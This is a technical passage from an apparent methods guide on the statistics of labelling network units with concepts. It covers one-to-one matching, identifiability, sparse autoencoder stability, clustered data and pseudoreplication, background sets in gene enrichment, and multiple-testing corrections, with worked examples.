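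Ten units and ten concepts allow 3,628,800 one-to-one assignments. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, in time that grows with the cube of the number of units. Without a minimum score, it would also assign poor names to complete the set, such as "reeds" for unit 3. Peng and colleagues also use a stricter rule, which accepts a pair only if neither member has another partner above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, that rule would name no units here, because units 1 and 2 both exceed the threshold for "duck".

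The right rule for matching units to concepts depends on the claim. Finding the best unit for each concept is enough to say that a network has some unit for ducks. An analyst who wants to say what a given unit does should report every concept that scores well, because the best name alone leaves out the others. A one-to-one assignment suits the stronger claim that the units and the concepts are the same variables in a different order, which is often false.

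### Units and concepts that do not pair off

Some units respond to several concepts. In an autoencoder with 4,096 units, Peng and colleagues describe one that is active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. With enough texts, all three names would probably pass Fisher's test, but each would have limited precision because many of the unit's activations come from the other two topics. Peng and colleagues found separate units for these topics in an autoencoder with 131,072 units.

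The opposite problem is a concept spread over several units. Peng and colleagues tested for inputs that begin with the letter a. In an autoencoder with 512 units, a single unit was active on 88% to 100% of the inputs beginning with ab, ah, ap or as. In one with 2,048 units, the general unit was active on every input beginning with ah, but on only 24% of those beginning with ab, 34% with ap and 39% with as. Three specialised units were active on 78% to 89% of the inputs with those last three prefixes. Each specialised unit would be significantly associated with "begins with a", and its precision for that name could be close to 100%, but its recall would be low.

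An analyst can handle such cases by scoring several units as a group and counting the group as active when any member is active, much as Klotz and colleagues do in their benchmark. Adding a unit to the group can never lower recall, so the analyst has to check precision and keep the group small. Splitting may also depend on how the autoencoder was set up. Peng and colleagues found that the general unit for the letter "a" dipped in middle-sized autoencoders and recovered in the largest, and that the dip vanished when they allowed the smaller autoencoders more active units per input.

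A third difficulty is that a unit may express a concept through the strength of its activation. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, studied a network that classifies bird photographs and found a direction in its latent space with white birds at one end and black birds at the other. A 2×2 table that counted only high values as active would suggest the name "white" and group the black birds with all the other inactive items. Leemann and colleagues instead used a rank correlation, which uses the whole range of values.

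### When matching can succeed

Every matching rule assumes that there are good matches to find. Suppose images differ in the size and the brightness of an object, and the two vary independently, each following a standard normal distribution. Training might produce one unit for size and one for brightness. It might equally produce

u₁ = (size + brightness)/√2,  u₂ = (size − brightness)/√2,

which contain the same information and allow an equally good reconstruction. Call an object large or bright if it is above the median, and a unit active if it is above its own median. Then 75% of the images that activate u₁ show a large object, and 75% show a bright one. A hundred images are enough for Fisher's test to accept both names. A one-to-one assignment would call one unit "size" and the other "brightness", more or less at random, and both names would be wrong.

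Size and brightness are identifiable if every model that fits the data equally well must contain them, apart from changes in the order or scale of the units. Matching reverses any reordering, and the analyst can adjust each unit's threshold if the units are rescaled separately. If an equally good model can mix size and brightness together in its units, they are not identifiable, because no choice of names will reverse the mixing.

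*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from systems that combine a network with fixed logical rules. A network looks at two handwritten digits, one at a time, and assigns a number to each. A fixed rule adds the numbers, and training checks only the sum. Suppose the only training examples are a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network could get both sums right by reading every digit correctly, but it could also do so by reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the network gets the right answers from the wrong concepts.

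In this case the digits are only shuffled. The output "4" is active on exactly the images that show a 2, so an analyst with some labelled digits can rename it "2" and do the same for the others. But the network could also map both 2 and 5 to 4, 3 to 1, and 4 to 5. The sums would still be correct, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, but the output "4" would be active on every 2 and every 5. If the two digits are equally common, the names "2" and "5" each have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% for this output, and with enough images both are highly significant. Renaming the output cannot separate the two digits, because the network has merged them.

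Marconato and colleagues therefore argue that matching works only if the network has identified the true concepts up to their order and a reversible transformation of each one. They think this is unlikely to happen by chance. Better training can help. If the training set also includes two 5s with the sum 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, only the correct reading fits all four examples. A penalty for failing to reconstruct the input also discourages merging, because the output "4" would have to be decoded as both a 2 and a 5. Autoencoders have this penalty built in, but it does not discourage mixtures such as u₁ and u₂.

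### Recovering concepts without labels

Leemann and colleagues ask when a method can find the true concepts in an already trained network without any labels. They assume that the network's activations e are a linear mixture of the concept values z, so that e = Dz for some invertible matrix D. A method succeeds if it finds a matrix M for which Me equals z up to order and scale. They consider four methods, each with its own conditions:

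| Method | Distribution of the concepts | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network encodes them in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one of them normal | None |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Any | Small changes in different concepts affect different pixels |
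| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Any | Effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative strengths vary between images |

The example of size and brightness shows why ICA allows only one normal distribution. If size and brightness are independent and normal with equal variances, so are u₁ and u₂, and their distribution doesn't show which pair is the right one. Leemann and colleagues proposed DMA and IMA because real concepts are often correlated. Both also require the network to be unaffected by changes in the image that no concept produces. The extra condition on IMA excludes cases such as a sky divided into left and right halves, when one could just as well divide it into upper and lower halves.

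They tested the methods on artificial images of geometric shapes that vary in six properties, correlating one pair of properties at a time. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each recovered direction predicts exactly one property and each property has one direction. They trained four kinds of autoencoder designed to give each property its own unit. The original units scored between 0.49 and 0.71. DMA gave the best result in 11 of 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair, and its largest improvement was 29%, from 0.50 to 0.64. In the twelfth, the original units scored 0.71 and every method lowered that score.

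In a network trained to classify the images, the units scored only 0.24 to 0.29. ICA raised this to 0.65 when the properties were uncorrelated. When two of them were correlated, DMA did best, with scores from 0.39 to 0.44. These results are a reason for caution in naming single units, because even autoencoders designed to separate the properties did so incompletely, and the classifier hardly did so at all. The remedies are also limited, because most real images meet their conditions only approximately, as Leemann and colleagues acknowledge, and the condition about pixels has no obvious counterpart for text or gene activity.

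### Different runs, different units

Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity to single out the right units. If this works, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights should learn the same units in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the units of two such autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm. They measured similarity by the cosine between weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a unit as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

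Autoencoders with about 32,000 units on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their units, while those with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Matching each unit to its nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour was already matched to another unit, made little difference. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the units in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

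Labels would not have exposed the problem, because many unshared units are easy to name. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which texts activate it, but its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, units shared by more runs had better descriptions, so a good name is weak evidence of stability. The name may be accurate without showing that the language model itself contains a separate variable for such citations.

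The instability depends on the autoencoder's design and training. The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added units or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. The overlap was higher in older designs that use a sparsity penalty instead of the TopK rule, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of that kind found that more than 90% of units were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a definitive list of its features.

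Peng and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of sparse features, an autoencoder too small to hold them all should still find the most common ones. About 70% of the units in their autoencoders with 4,096 units had a match in every one of five larger autoencoders, and common units were more likely to persist. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of units matched, while principal components matched in at most 15% of cases. They used the same similarity threshold as Paulo and Belrose, 0.7, and their range for different data includes both of Paulo and Belrose's figures for different starting weights. The two papers therefore disagree mostly about how to interpret the numbers. An analyst can avoid much of the dispute by training several autoencoders and checking whether a named unit reappears.

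### What a few labels can fix

Labels can settle the order of the units, and it may not take many of them. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, assume that training has already recovered the true variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the units at once, with a penalty that pushes the weights of most units to zero. They then choose the one-to-one assignment with the largest total weight. In the simplest version, the number of labelled items that suffices is

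n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²,

where d is the number of units, p the number of terms the regression uses for each unit, σ the noise in the labels, δ the accepted probability of error, E the required accuracy of the weights and c a constant that depends on how correlated the units are. Since d appears only inside a logarithm, going from 100 units to 10,000 raises the requirement by little more than half if p = 1 and δ = 0.05. The proof does require correlations between different units to stay below about 0.07, but the method also worked in experiments with much stronger ones.

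The number of labels needed in practice depended on the model that had learned the units. On one artificial data set with ten variables, the linear version of the method misassigned 3% of one model's units when given 10 labelled items, and none when given 20. For another model trained on the same data, it misassigned 56% with 10 items, 20% with 100, 2% with 1,000 and none with 10,000. A plain rank correlation, followed by the same one-to-one assignment, also made no errors on the first model's units with 100 items. When training has separated the variables well, simple measures of association are enough to name them.

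A method can assign every unit to the correct concept even when the units fit their concepts poorly. With 10,000 labelled items, each unit of the weaker model explained on average only 28% of the variance of its assigned concept, against 77% for the stronger model. Fokkema and colleagues determined the correct assignment for these data from correlations on a separate test set, so an error of zero means that the method's assignment matched the one given by those correlations. This can happen even when most of what a unit encodes is something other than its concept.

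## Dependent observations and the choice of background set

Fisher's p-value is exact only if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that every shuffle of the concept labels is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Rows that come in related groups are usually not exchangeable, because free shuffling breaks up the groups.

### Tokens, patches and cells

Suppose a concept's tokens and a unit's activations are each concentrated in a few documents, for unrelated reasons. If one document happens to contain many of both, it can add dozens of tokens to the overlap. Fisher's test counts this single coincidence as dozens of separate ones. Free shuffling scatters the concept's tokens across all the documents, so the shuffled overlaps almost never contain such a coincidence.

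Image patches and cells are also often dependent observations. Neighbouring patches of an image often show the same object, and cells from one donor share that person's genes, illnesses and laboratory handling. Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for treating such observations as independent. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* found correlations among cells from the same individual in several data sets and cell types. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* simulated cells from several replicates (such as animals) and randomly labelled each replicate "control" or "treatment". Methods that compared the cells directly found hundreds of genes that seemed to differ between the groups, although the simulation contained no real difference.

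### How much clustering inflates z

Suppose there are N rows in clusters of m rows each. Let uᵢ be 1 if the unit is active on row i and 0 if not, minus the unit's average over all rows, and define cᵢ in the same way for the concept. The observed overlap minus the expected overlap is then S = Σ uᵢcᵢ. If unit and concept are independent of each other, S has mean zero and variance

Var(S) = Σᵢ Σⱼ E(uᵢuⱼ) E(cᵢcⱼ).

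Write σ₁² and σ₂² for the variances of u and c, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the correlations between two rows of the same cluster. Each of the N terms with i = j equals σ₁²σ₂². A pair of different rows from the same cluster contributes ρ₁σ₁² × ρ₂σ₂², and a pair from different clusters contributes nothing. Since every row shares its cluster with m − 1 others,

Var(S) = N σ₁²σ₂² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂].

In a large table, Fisher's test in effect uses only the part before the bracket. The analyst can correct z by dividing it by the square root of the bracket.

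In the earlier table of a million tokens, the overlap was 140 against an expected 100, with z = 4.04. Suppose these tokens come from 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each, and both correlations are 0.1. If a concept is present on 1% of tokens, a token then has an 11% chance of having it when another token from the same document does. The bracket is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99, so z falls to 1.65 and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.00008 to about 0.05.

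If the analyst labels whole documents, for example as "legal text", all tokens in a document have the same label, so ρ₂ = 1. The bracket becomes 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, and z falls to 0.57, with a p-value of about 0.29. The concept's 10,000 tokens come from only 20 documents, so an excess of 40 tokens could easily arise by chance.

When ρ₂ = 1, the bracket is the "design effect" that Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts written by the same person and defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Economists call a similar expression the Moulton factor. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that ignoring clusters can cause enormous mistakes when the clusters are large.

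When clusters differ in size, Kish's approximation uses the average size for m. For documents, this can make the correction too small, because long documents contribute far more pairs. If half the documents have 100 tokens and half have 900, the average is 500, but repeating the derivation gives an effective m of 820. With both correlations at 0.1, the bracket is 9.2 instead of 5.99.

The inflation depends on the product of the two correlations, so clustering causes none if it affects only the unit or only the concept. A negative product makes the usual test too cautious. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) reports a simulation with 40 clusters of ten observations, in which the errors had a within-cluster correlation of 0.771. For a variable that was constant within each cluster, the true variance was 7.94 times the usual estimate, which equals 1 + 9 × 0.771. For a variable that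 had the same average in every cluster, it was 0.229 times the usual estimate, which equals 1 + 9 × (−1/9) × 0.771 because the variable's within-cluster correlation is −1/9. A concept such as "first token of the document", which occurs exactly once in each document, behaves like the second variable.

*Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* gives the number of biological samples, not cells, as the true sample size. For conditions that vary only between donors, the formula is a little less severe than this. Dividing the number of cells by the bracket gives the number of independent cells that would carry the same information. With six donors and ρ₁ = 0.1, this number rises toward a limit of 60 as the analyst adds cells.

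### Testing documents instead of tokens

The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen token from each document. The remaining tokens are independent if the documents are, but this discards most of the data. If 2,000 tokens remain, and the unit and the concept are each present on 1% of them, the overlap expected by chance is 0.2 tokens.

If the label belongs to the whole document, it is better to summarise each document by the share of its tokens on which the unit is active, then use a rank test to compare the 20 documents that have the concept with the other 1,980. The single-cell equivalent is "pseudobulk" analysis, which combines the cells of each replicate before testing. *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* applied it to an early data set on Alzheimer's disease. In the original cell-by-cell analysis, most of the differing genes were in neurons, the most numerous cells,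 and only 3% were in microglia, the brain's immune cells. In the pseudobulk analysis, 96% were in microglia, which fits other evidence about where genetic risk for the disease acts.

Permuting whole clusters works for both kinds of label. For whole-document labels, the analyst shuffles the 20 labels over the 2,000 documents and recounts the overlap after each shuffle. If the label varies from token to token, the analyst can move each document's whole sequence of labels onto the activations of another document. This preserves the runs in both the labels and the activations but removes any link between them. The documents must be exchangeable even though the tokens are not, so the analyst should swap sequences only between documents of similar length. Shuffling labels within each document is a stratified test of a different hypothesis.

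Cluster permutation also shows that data from only a few donors can provide limited evidence. If three of six donors have a disease, there are only C(6, 3) = 20 ways to assign the disease labels, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.05 however many cells each donor provides. By contrast, *Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics* notes that published comparisons of about six samples often report p-values near 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and attributes this to pseudoreplication.

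A mixed model gives each document its own base rate:

log odds(unit active) = α + β × concept + b,

where b is a normally distributed term that all tokens in a document share, and β is the log odds ratio after allowing for it. The model uses all the tokens and produces an interval for the effect. But it assumes that any two tokens in a document are equally related, whereas neighbouring tokens are probably more alike than distant ones.

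Cluster-robust methods avoid this assumption. The analyst sums uᵢcᵢ within each document, then divides the grand total by the square root of the sum of the squared document totals. The resulting z allows for any pattern of dependence within documents. However, Cameron and Miller (2022), in slides also titled *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that such tests reject too often when there are few clusters, and sometimes when there are many. In the example with whole-document labels, only 20 documents have the concept, so permutation would be safer.

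### Which items belong in the table

In the enrichment design, the background set should contain every gene that could have been among the unit's top genes, and no others. Suppose a model represents 5,000 genes, including all 250 genes of a pathway, and 5 of a unit's top 100 genes belong to the pathway. The pathway makes up 5% of the model's genes, so 5 is the number expected by chance. If the analyst instead uses a standard list of 20,000 human genes as the background, the pathway makes up only 1.25% of the background, and the same overlap looks like a fourfold enrichment.

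| Background | Genes | Expected overlap | Observed overlap | Odds ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes in the model | 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| All listed genes | 20,000 | 1.25 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.008 |

The 15,000 extra genes could never have entered the top 100, because the model does not represent them. They all go into the cell for genes that are neither selected nor in the pathway, which makes the pathway look rare. The p-value is calculated correctly, but it comes from a useless comparison of the top genes with a random draw from a list that is mostly absent from the model. The mistake would lower the p-value of any pathway that is well represented in the model, so it tends to produce the same names for many units.

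*Scalable context-dependent single-cell eQTL mapping reveals disease-relevant regulatory variation beyond static models* correctly uses as its background the 16,636 genes that its main analysis tested and could therefore have selected. But *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) found an appropriate background described in only 8 of 197 published analyses of this type. It also reanalysed seven experiments, which had detected on average about 38% of all annotated genes. The gene sets significant against all annotated genes and those significant against the detected genes had an average intersection over union of only 0.44. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* tested one set of 729 genes against four backgrounds, and the results were least significant on average with the background that best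 matched the genes eligible for selection.

A background can also be too small. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) found that some popular software drops every gene that isn't in any gene set in the chosen database. This removes most of the background when the database is KEGG, a pathway database which covered 2,727 genes in the version used. Putting the genes back raised the number of significant gene sets by 31% to 94% in six of seven experiments.

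Dropping unannotated genes from the background matters when the selected genes are better studied than the rest. Suppose that half of the 5,000 genes in the example have some annotation, but 80 of the unit's top 100 do. The expected overlap is then 80 × 250/2,500 = 8 without the unannotated genes, compared with 100 × 250/5,000 = 5 with them. One argument for the smaller background is that nobody knows whether an unstudied gene belongs to the pathway. The larger background is suitable if the unit's name means only that its top genes include more known pathway genes than expected by chance. Reporting both results shows how much the name depends on past research.

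### Correlated genes

Even with the right background, the genes may be dependent on one another. Expression of genes in a pathway often rises and falls together, so if one of them is in a unit's top list, others are likely to be there too. Autoencoders make this especially likely, because they compress data by using the same units to represent genes that vary together.

Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguished two null hypotheses for experiments that compare two groups of people. The null hypothesis of a competitive test is that genes in the set differ between the groups no more often than genes outside it. The null hypothesis of a self-contained test is that no gene in the set differs. Fisher's test on a gene table is competitive. It treats the genes as a random sample and the people as fixed, although a replication would recruit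 new people and measure the same genes. A small p-value therefore does not show that new people would give the same result.

To measure the effect of correlation, they simulated 10,000 genes in 20 people, with 100 sets of 100 genes each. No gene truly differed between the two groups of ten. They selected genes with a t-test at the 5% level, then tested each set for an excess of selected genes. The share of sets that were falsely significant depended on the correlation within the sets:

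| Correlation | At the 5% level | At the 0.1% level | At the 0.0001% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.058% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.70% | 0.058% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 9.7% | 5.8% |

Dependence between observations raises the false rejection rate moderately at the 5% level, but far more at the very strict levels that analysts use when they run many tests. With a correlation of 0.5, false rejections at the strictest level are 18,000 times as common as they should be.

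Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010) confirmed this with 202 real data sets in *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*. They shuffled the group labels in each data set 10,000 times, which removed any true difference but kept the correlations between genes. They tested the gene sets with a chi-squared test and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At most 5% of the shuffles should have produced any significant set, but often more than 50% did, and sometimes more than 80%. The variance of their test statistic grew in proportion to (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of genes in the set and ρ is their average correlation, as it does for whole-document labels. Computing the p-values from shuffles of whole samples brought the error rate back to 5%.

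Other studies found a smaller excess of false positives. *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods* shuffled the labels in 42 data sets and found that the standard test gave 2.5% false positives at the 1% level. In the simulations of *Probabilistic prioritization of candidate pathway association with pathway score*, the false positive rate at the 5% level reached about 10% and hardly changed with correlations up to 0.3. These results are compatible with Gatti's because the two studies counted errors per gene set at ordinary significance levels, while Gatti and colleagues counted data sets with at least one error after a strict correction. In Goeman and Bühlmann's simulation, a correlation of 0.3 gave a false positive rate of only 2.2% at the 1% level.

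In *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021) show how plausible the false names can be. They made random brain maps by assigning a random number to each area, ranked genes by how well their activity matched each map, and tested the rankings for enrichment. With real gene data from mice, the average category was significant for 1.5% of the random maps, compared with 0.002% when they also scrambled the gene data. "Learning" was significant for 20% of the maps and "regulation of synaptic plasticity" for 23%. A researcher who found either category for a real brain map would have little reason to doubt it. Fulcher and colleagues recommend comparing each category's score with its scores on many random maps, a comparison that keeps the correlations between genes intact.

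Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests that shuffle people instead of genes, but this advice does not carry over well to naming units. A unit computed from gene activity is bound to be associated with some genes, so dozens of pathways could be significant in a self-contained test even if their genes are no more associated with the unit than other genes are. A name such as "immune response" implies that the unit follows this pathway more than the rest, which is a competitive claim. The method of Fulcher and colleagues suits this claim better. The analyst could rank the genes along many random directions in the latent space and count how often the pathway overlaps with the top genes at least as much as it does for the unit. The same check would be useful for Kendiukhov's tables of 20 top genes.

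### Sixty-four components of a variational autoencoder

de Weerd, Guala and colleagues (2024), in *Latent space arithmetic on data embeddings from healthy multi-tissue human RNA-seq*, made their background explicit. They trained a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent number instead of a single value, on gene activity in healthy tissue. The data comprised about 17,400 samples from 948 donors, and the model had 16,819 genes and 64 latent units.

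They named the 64 principal components of the latent space rather than its individual units, because they expected biological processes to be spread over several units. Each component is a combination of units. They shifted the samples by five standard deviations along each component, decoded the result and took the 500 genes that changed most. They then tested these genes for overlap with each KEGG pathway, using a one-sided Fisher's test with all 16,819 genes as the background and a Bonferroni correction. This gave 3,594 significant pairs of component and pathway, with a median odds ratio of 30.8. For a pathway of 100 genes, that odds ratio means that about 46 are in the top 500, when about 3 would be expected by chance.

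Every gene in the background is an output of the model and could have reached the top 500, so the error with the 20,000-gene list cannot occur here. The associations are also far too strong to result only from the size of the table. De Weerd and colleagues do not say whether, before testing, they removed pathway genes that the model lacks, as the software *paraORA* does automatically. Counting such genes would make the expected overlap too high and the test too conservative. They also limited the model to genes in STRING, a database of protein interactions, so the results apply to relatively well-studied genes.

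The correlation between genes is a more serious difficulty. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when the tests depend on one another, but it requires each p-value to be correct, and correlated genes make the p-values too small. The same problem affects de Weerd and colleagues' comparison with genes linked to diseases and other traits. Of 17,152 pairs of component and trait, 2,917 (17%) were significant at the uncorrected 5% level, against the 858 they expected by chance. In Goeman and Bühlmann's simulation, correlation alone produced rates of up to 15%. The baseline of 858 is therefore too low, although part of the excess is likely to be real, because genes linked to one disease are probably less correlated than the simulated genes.

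De Weerd and colleagues could have calculated a better baseline from a separate analysis, in which they decoded 100,000 random points of the latent space and found that most of the resulting gene sets had few or no known protein interactions. Testing these random gene sets against KEGG would show how many pathways a component matches merely because the model's genes vary together. It would not determine which name to use, since the 3,594 pairs average 56 pathways per component.

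## Testing every unit against every concept

Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 units and the analyst has labels for 50 concepts. Testing every unit against every concept takes 50,000 tests. Even if no unit is related to any concept, on average up to 5% of the tests will be significant at the 5% level, which gives up to 2,500 spurious pairs. Each unit is tested against 50 concepts, so if its tests are independent, the probability that it gets at least one spurious name is up to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

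These are upper limits, because Fisher's test is conservative. If every table had the margins of the earlier 20-image example, where the actual false positive rate at the 5% level is 1.8%, about 900 pairs would be significant and a meaningless unit would have a 60% chance of getting a name. Overlapping concepts such as "duck" and "bird" also lower that chance, but they make a unit with one false name more likely to have several. Most pairs in such a search are unrelated, and *Higher-order genetic interaction discovery with network-based biological priors* describes how the real associations get lost among the false ones. If 100 of the 50,000 pairs were real associations and the test found them all, they could make up only 4% of the significant results.

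### Four ways to correct a list of p-values

A correction can limit either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate. The first is the probability of at least one false rejection across all the tests. The second is the expected share of rejections that are false, counted as zero when there are no rejections. *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2015) explains the choice with examples from genetics. The family-wise rate suits a search for the one or two genes behind a disease, when following up a result takes years. Studies that expect many findings and can tolerate a few false leads are better suited to the false discovery rate. A catalogue of named units is more like these studies, unless someone intends to rely on one particular name.

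Suppose one unit is tested against ten concepts. The table lists its seven smallest p-values in order, with the limit that each of four procedures sets at the 5% level. The other three p-values are 0.21, 0.48 and 0.83.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
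| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| Rejections | | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

For m tests at significance level α, the Bonferroni limit is α/m. Here it is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and two p-values fall below it. Each test of a true null hypothesis rejects it with probability at most α/m. The probability of at least one false rejection, called the family-wise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most α. This holds however the tests depend on one another.

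Holm's procedure goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with α/(m − k + 1), and stops at the first one above its limit. The third p-value, 0.006, passes because its limit is now 0.0063, but the fourth fails. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni under any dependence between the tests and never rejects fewer hypotheses. With 50,000 tests the improvement is tiny, since even after 100 rejections the limit has risen only from 1 in a million to 1.002 in a million.

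The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kα/m, then rejects all hypotheses up to that rank. In the table this is rank 6, so the procedure also rejects the hypothesis at rank 4, although its p-value of 0.022 is above its limit of 0.020. The procedure uses the largest cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false rejections at or below α. A cut-off t lets through at most mt false rejections on average, so if k p-values fall below t, the estimated share is mt/k.

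The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds under fewer conditions than Bonferroni's. The procedure controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. *False discovery rate control for grouped hypotheses* also includes weak dependence, which it describes as common in biology. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the rate under any dependence by dividing every p-value threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This divisor is 2.93 for ten tests, and in the example the procedure rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni. For 50,000 tests the divisor is 11.4, so the threshold exceeds Bonferroni's only if there are at least 12 rejections.

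Suppose again that 100 of the 50,000 pairs are real, that their p-values are all extremely small, and that the p-values of the other pairs are uniformly distributed. Benjamini–Hochberg will then have a p-value limit of about 1 in 10,000 and reject about 105 hypotheses, five of them falsely. The limit will be about 9 in a million for Benjamini–Yekutieli and 1 in a million for Bonferroni. When real associations are weaker, the analyst will miss more of them with a lower limit.

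The false discovery rate is the share of false discoveries averaged over possible data sets, so the share of false names in a particular list can be much higher. If many units are nearly copies of one another, a coincidence that gives one of them a false name will give it to the others too. *Controlling false discovery exceedance for heterogeneous tests* (2019) studies procedures that instead limit the probability that the share of false discoveries exceeds a chosen bound.

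### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni's limit assumes the worst about dependence. If two units always activate together, they need only one correction between them, but Bonferroni counts both. The Westfall–Young method estimates from the data how much correction is necessary. For the 50,000 tests, it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the items' labels, moving each item's 50 labels together onto another item's activations.
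2. Calculate all 50,000 p-values and record the smallest. (With test statistics instead of p-values, one records the maximum.)
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Find the value that the smallest p-value reached in only 5% of the shuffles, and reject the pairs whose original p-values are at or below it.

Shuffling breaks every link between units and concepts but keeps the correlations among the units and among the concepts. If the 1,000 units consisted of 200 groups of five identical units, there would be only 10,000 different tests. If these were independent, the p-value threshold from shuffling would be about 5 in a million, five times Bonferroni's. Bonferroni's actual family-wise error rate would then be about 1% instead of the intended 5%.

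*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proved that no single cut-off can do much better than the Westfall-Young procedure when there are very many tests, few real effects, and dependence only within fairly small blocks. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 tests and ten real effects, the procedure found 20% to 250% more of those effects than Holm's procedure. The gains were largest with many tests and high correlations.

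The method keeps the family-wise error rate at the chosen level whenever every null hypothesis is true. When some are false, the usual proof also requires subset pivotality, which means that the p-values of the true null hypotheses have the same joint distribution as they would if all the null hypotheses were true. Meinshausen and colleagues show that this condition holds when Fisher's test is used to test one class variable against many others, as when one concept is tested against many units.

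The shuffling method's full guarantee may not hold when several concepts are tested at once. If unit 1 really follows ducks and unit 2 really follows lorries, the p-values for unit 1 with lorries and unit 2 with ducks can be correlated, and shuffling removes that correlation. An analyst who wants the full guarantee can run the method separately for each of the 50 concepts at a level of 0.05/50 = 0.001. This uses the correlation among units but not among concepts, and it takes more shuffles because the level is so small. Either way, the items must be exchangeable, so tokens from the same document have to be moved as a block.

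### Choosing the family of tests

The set of tests that a correction covers is called a family. Correcting at 5% within each unit can leave far more than 5% of the names false, though it may seem natural because the analyst names units one at a time. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 units are truly aligned with a concept and 900 are meaningless, and the analyst applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to each unit's 50 p-values. Every rejection in a meaningless unit is false, so the false discovery rate there is the probability of any rejection, which may be as high as 5%. On average, up to 45 meaningless units will get a name. If 45 do, and all 100 aligned units also get one, 45 of the 145 names (31%) are false.

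The procedure still meets its guarantee, because the average error rate over all 1,000 units is at most 5%. That average includes the 855 meaningless units that received no name, each of which counts as having no errors. But a reader of the catalogue sees only the named units. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) explains that, in general, correcting each family separately controls the error rate on average over all the families, but this control deteriorates when the analyst uses the same data to select which families to report.

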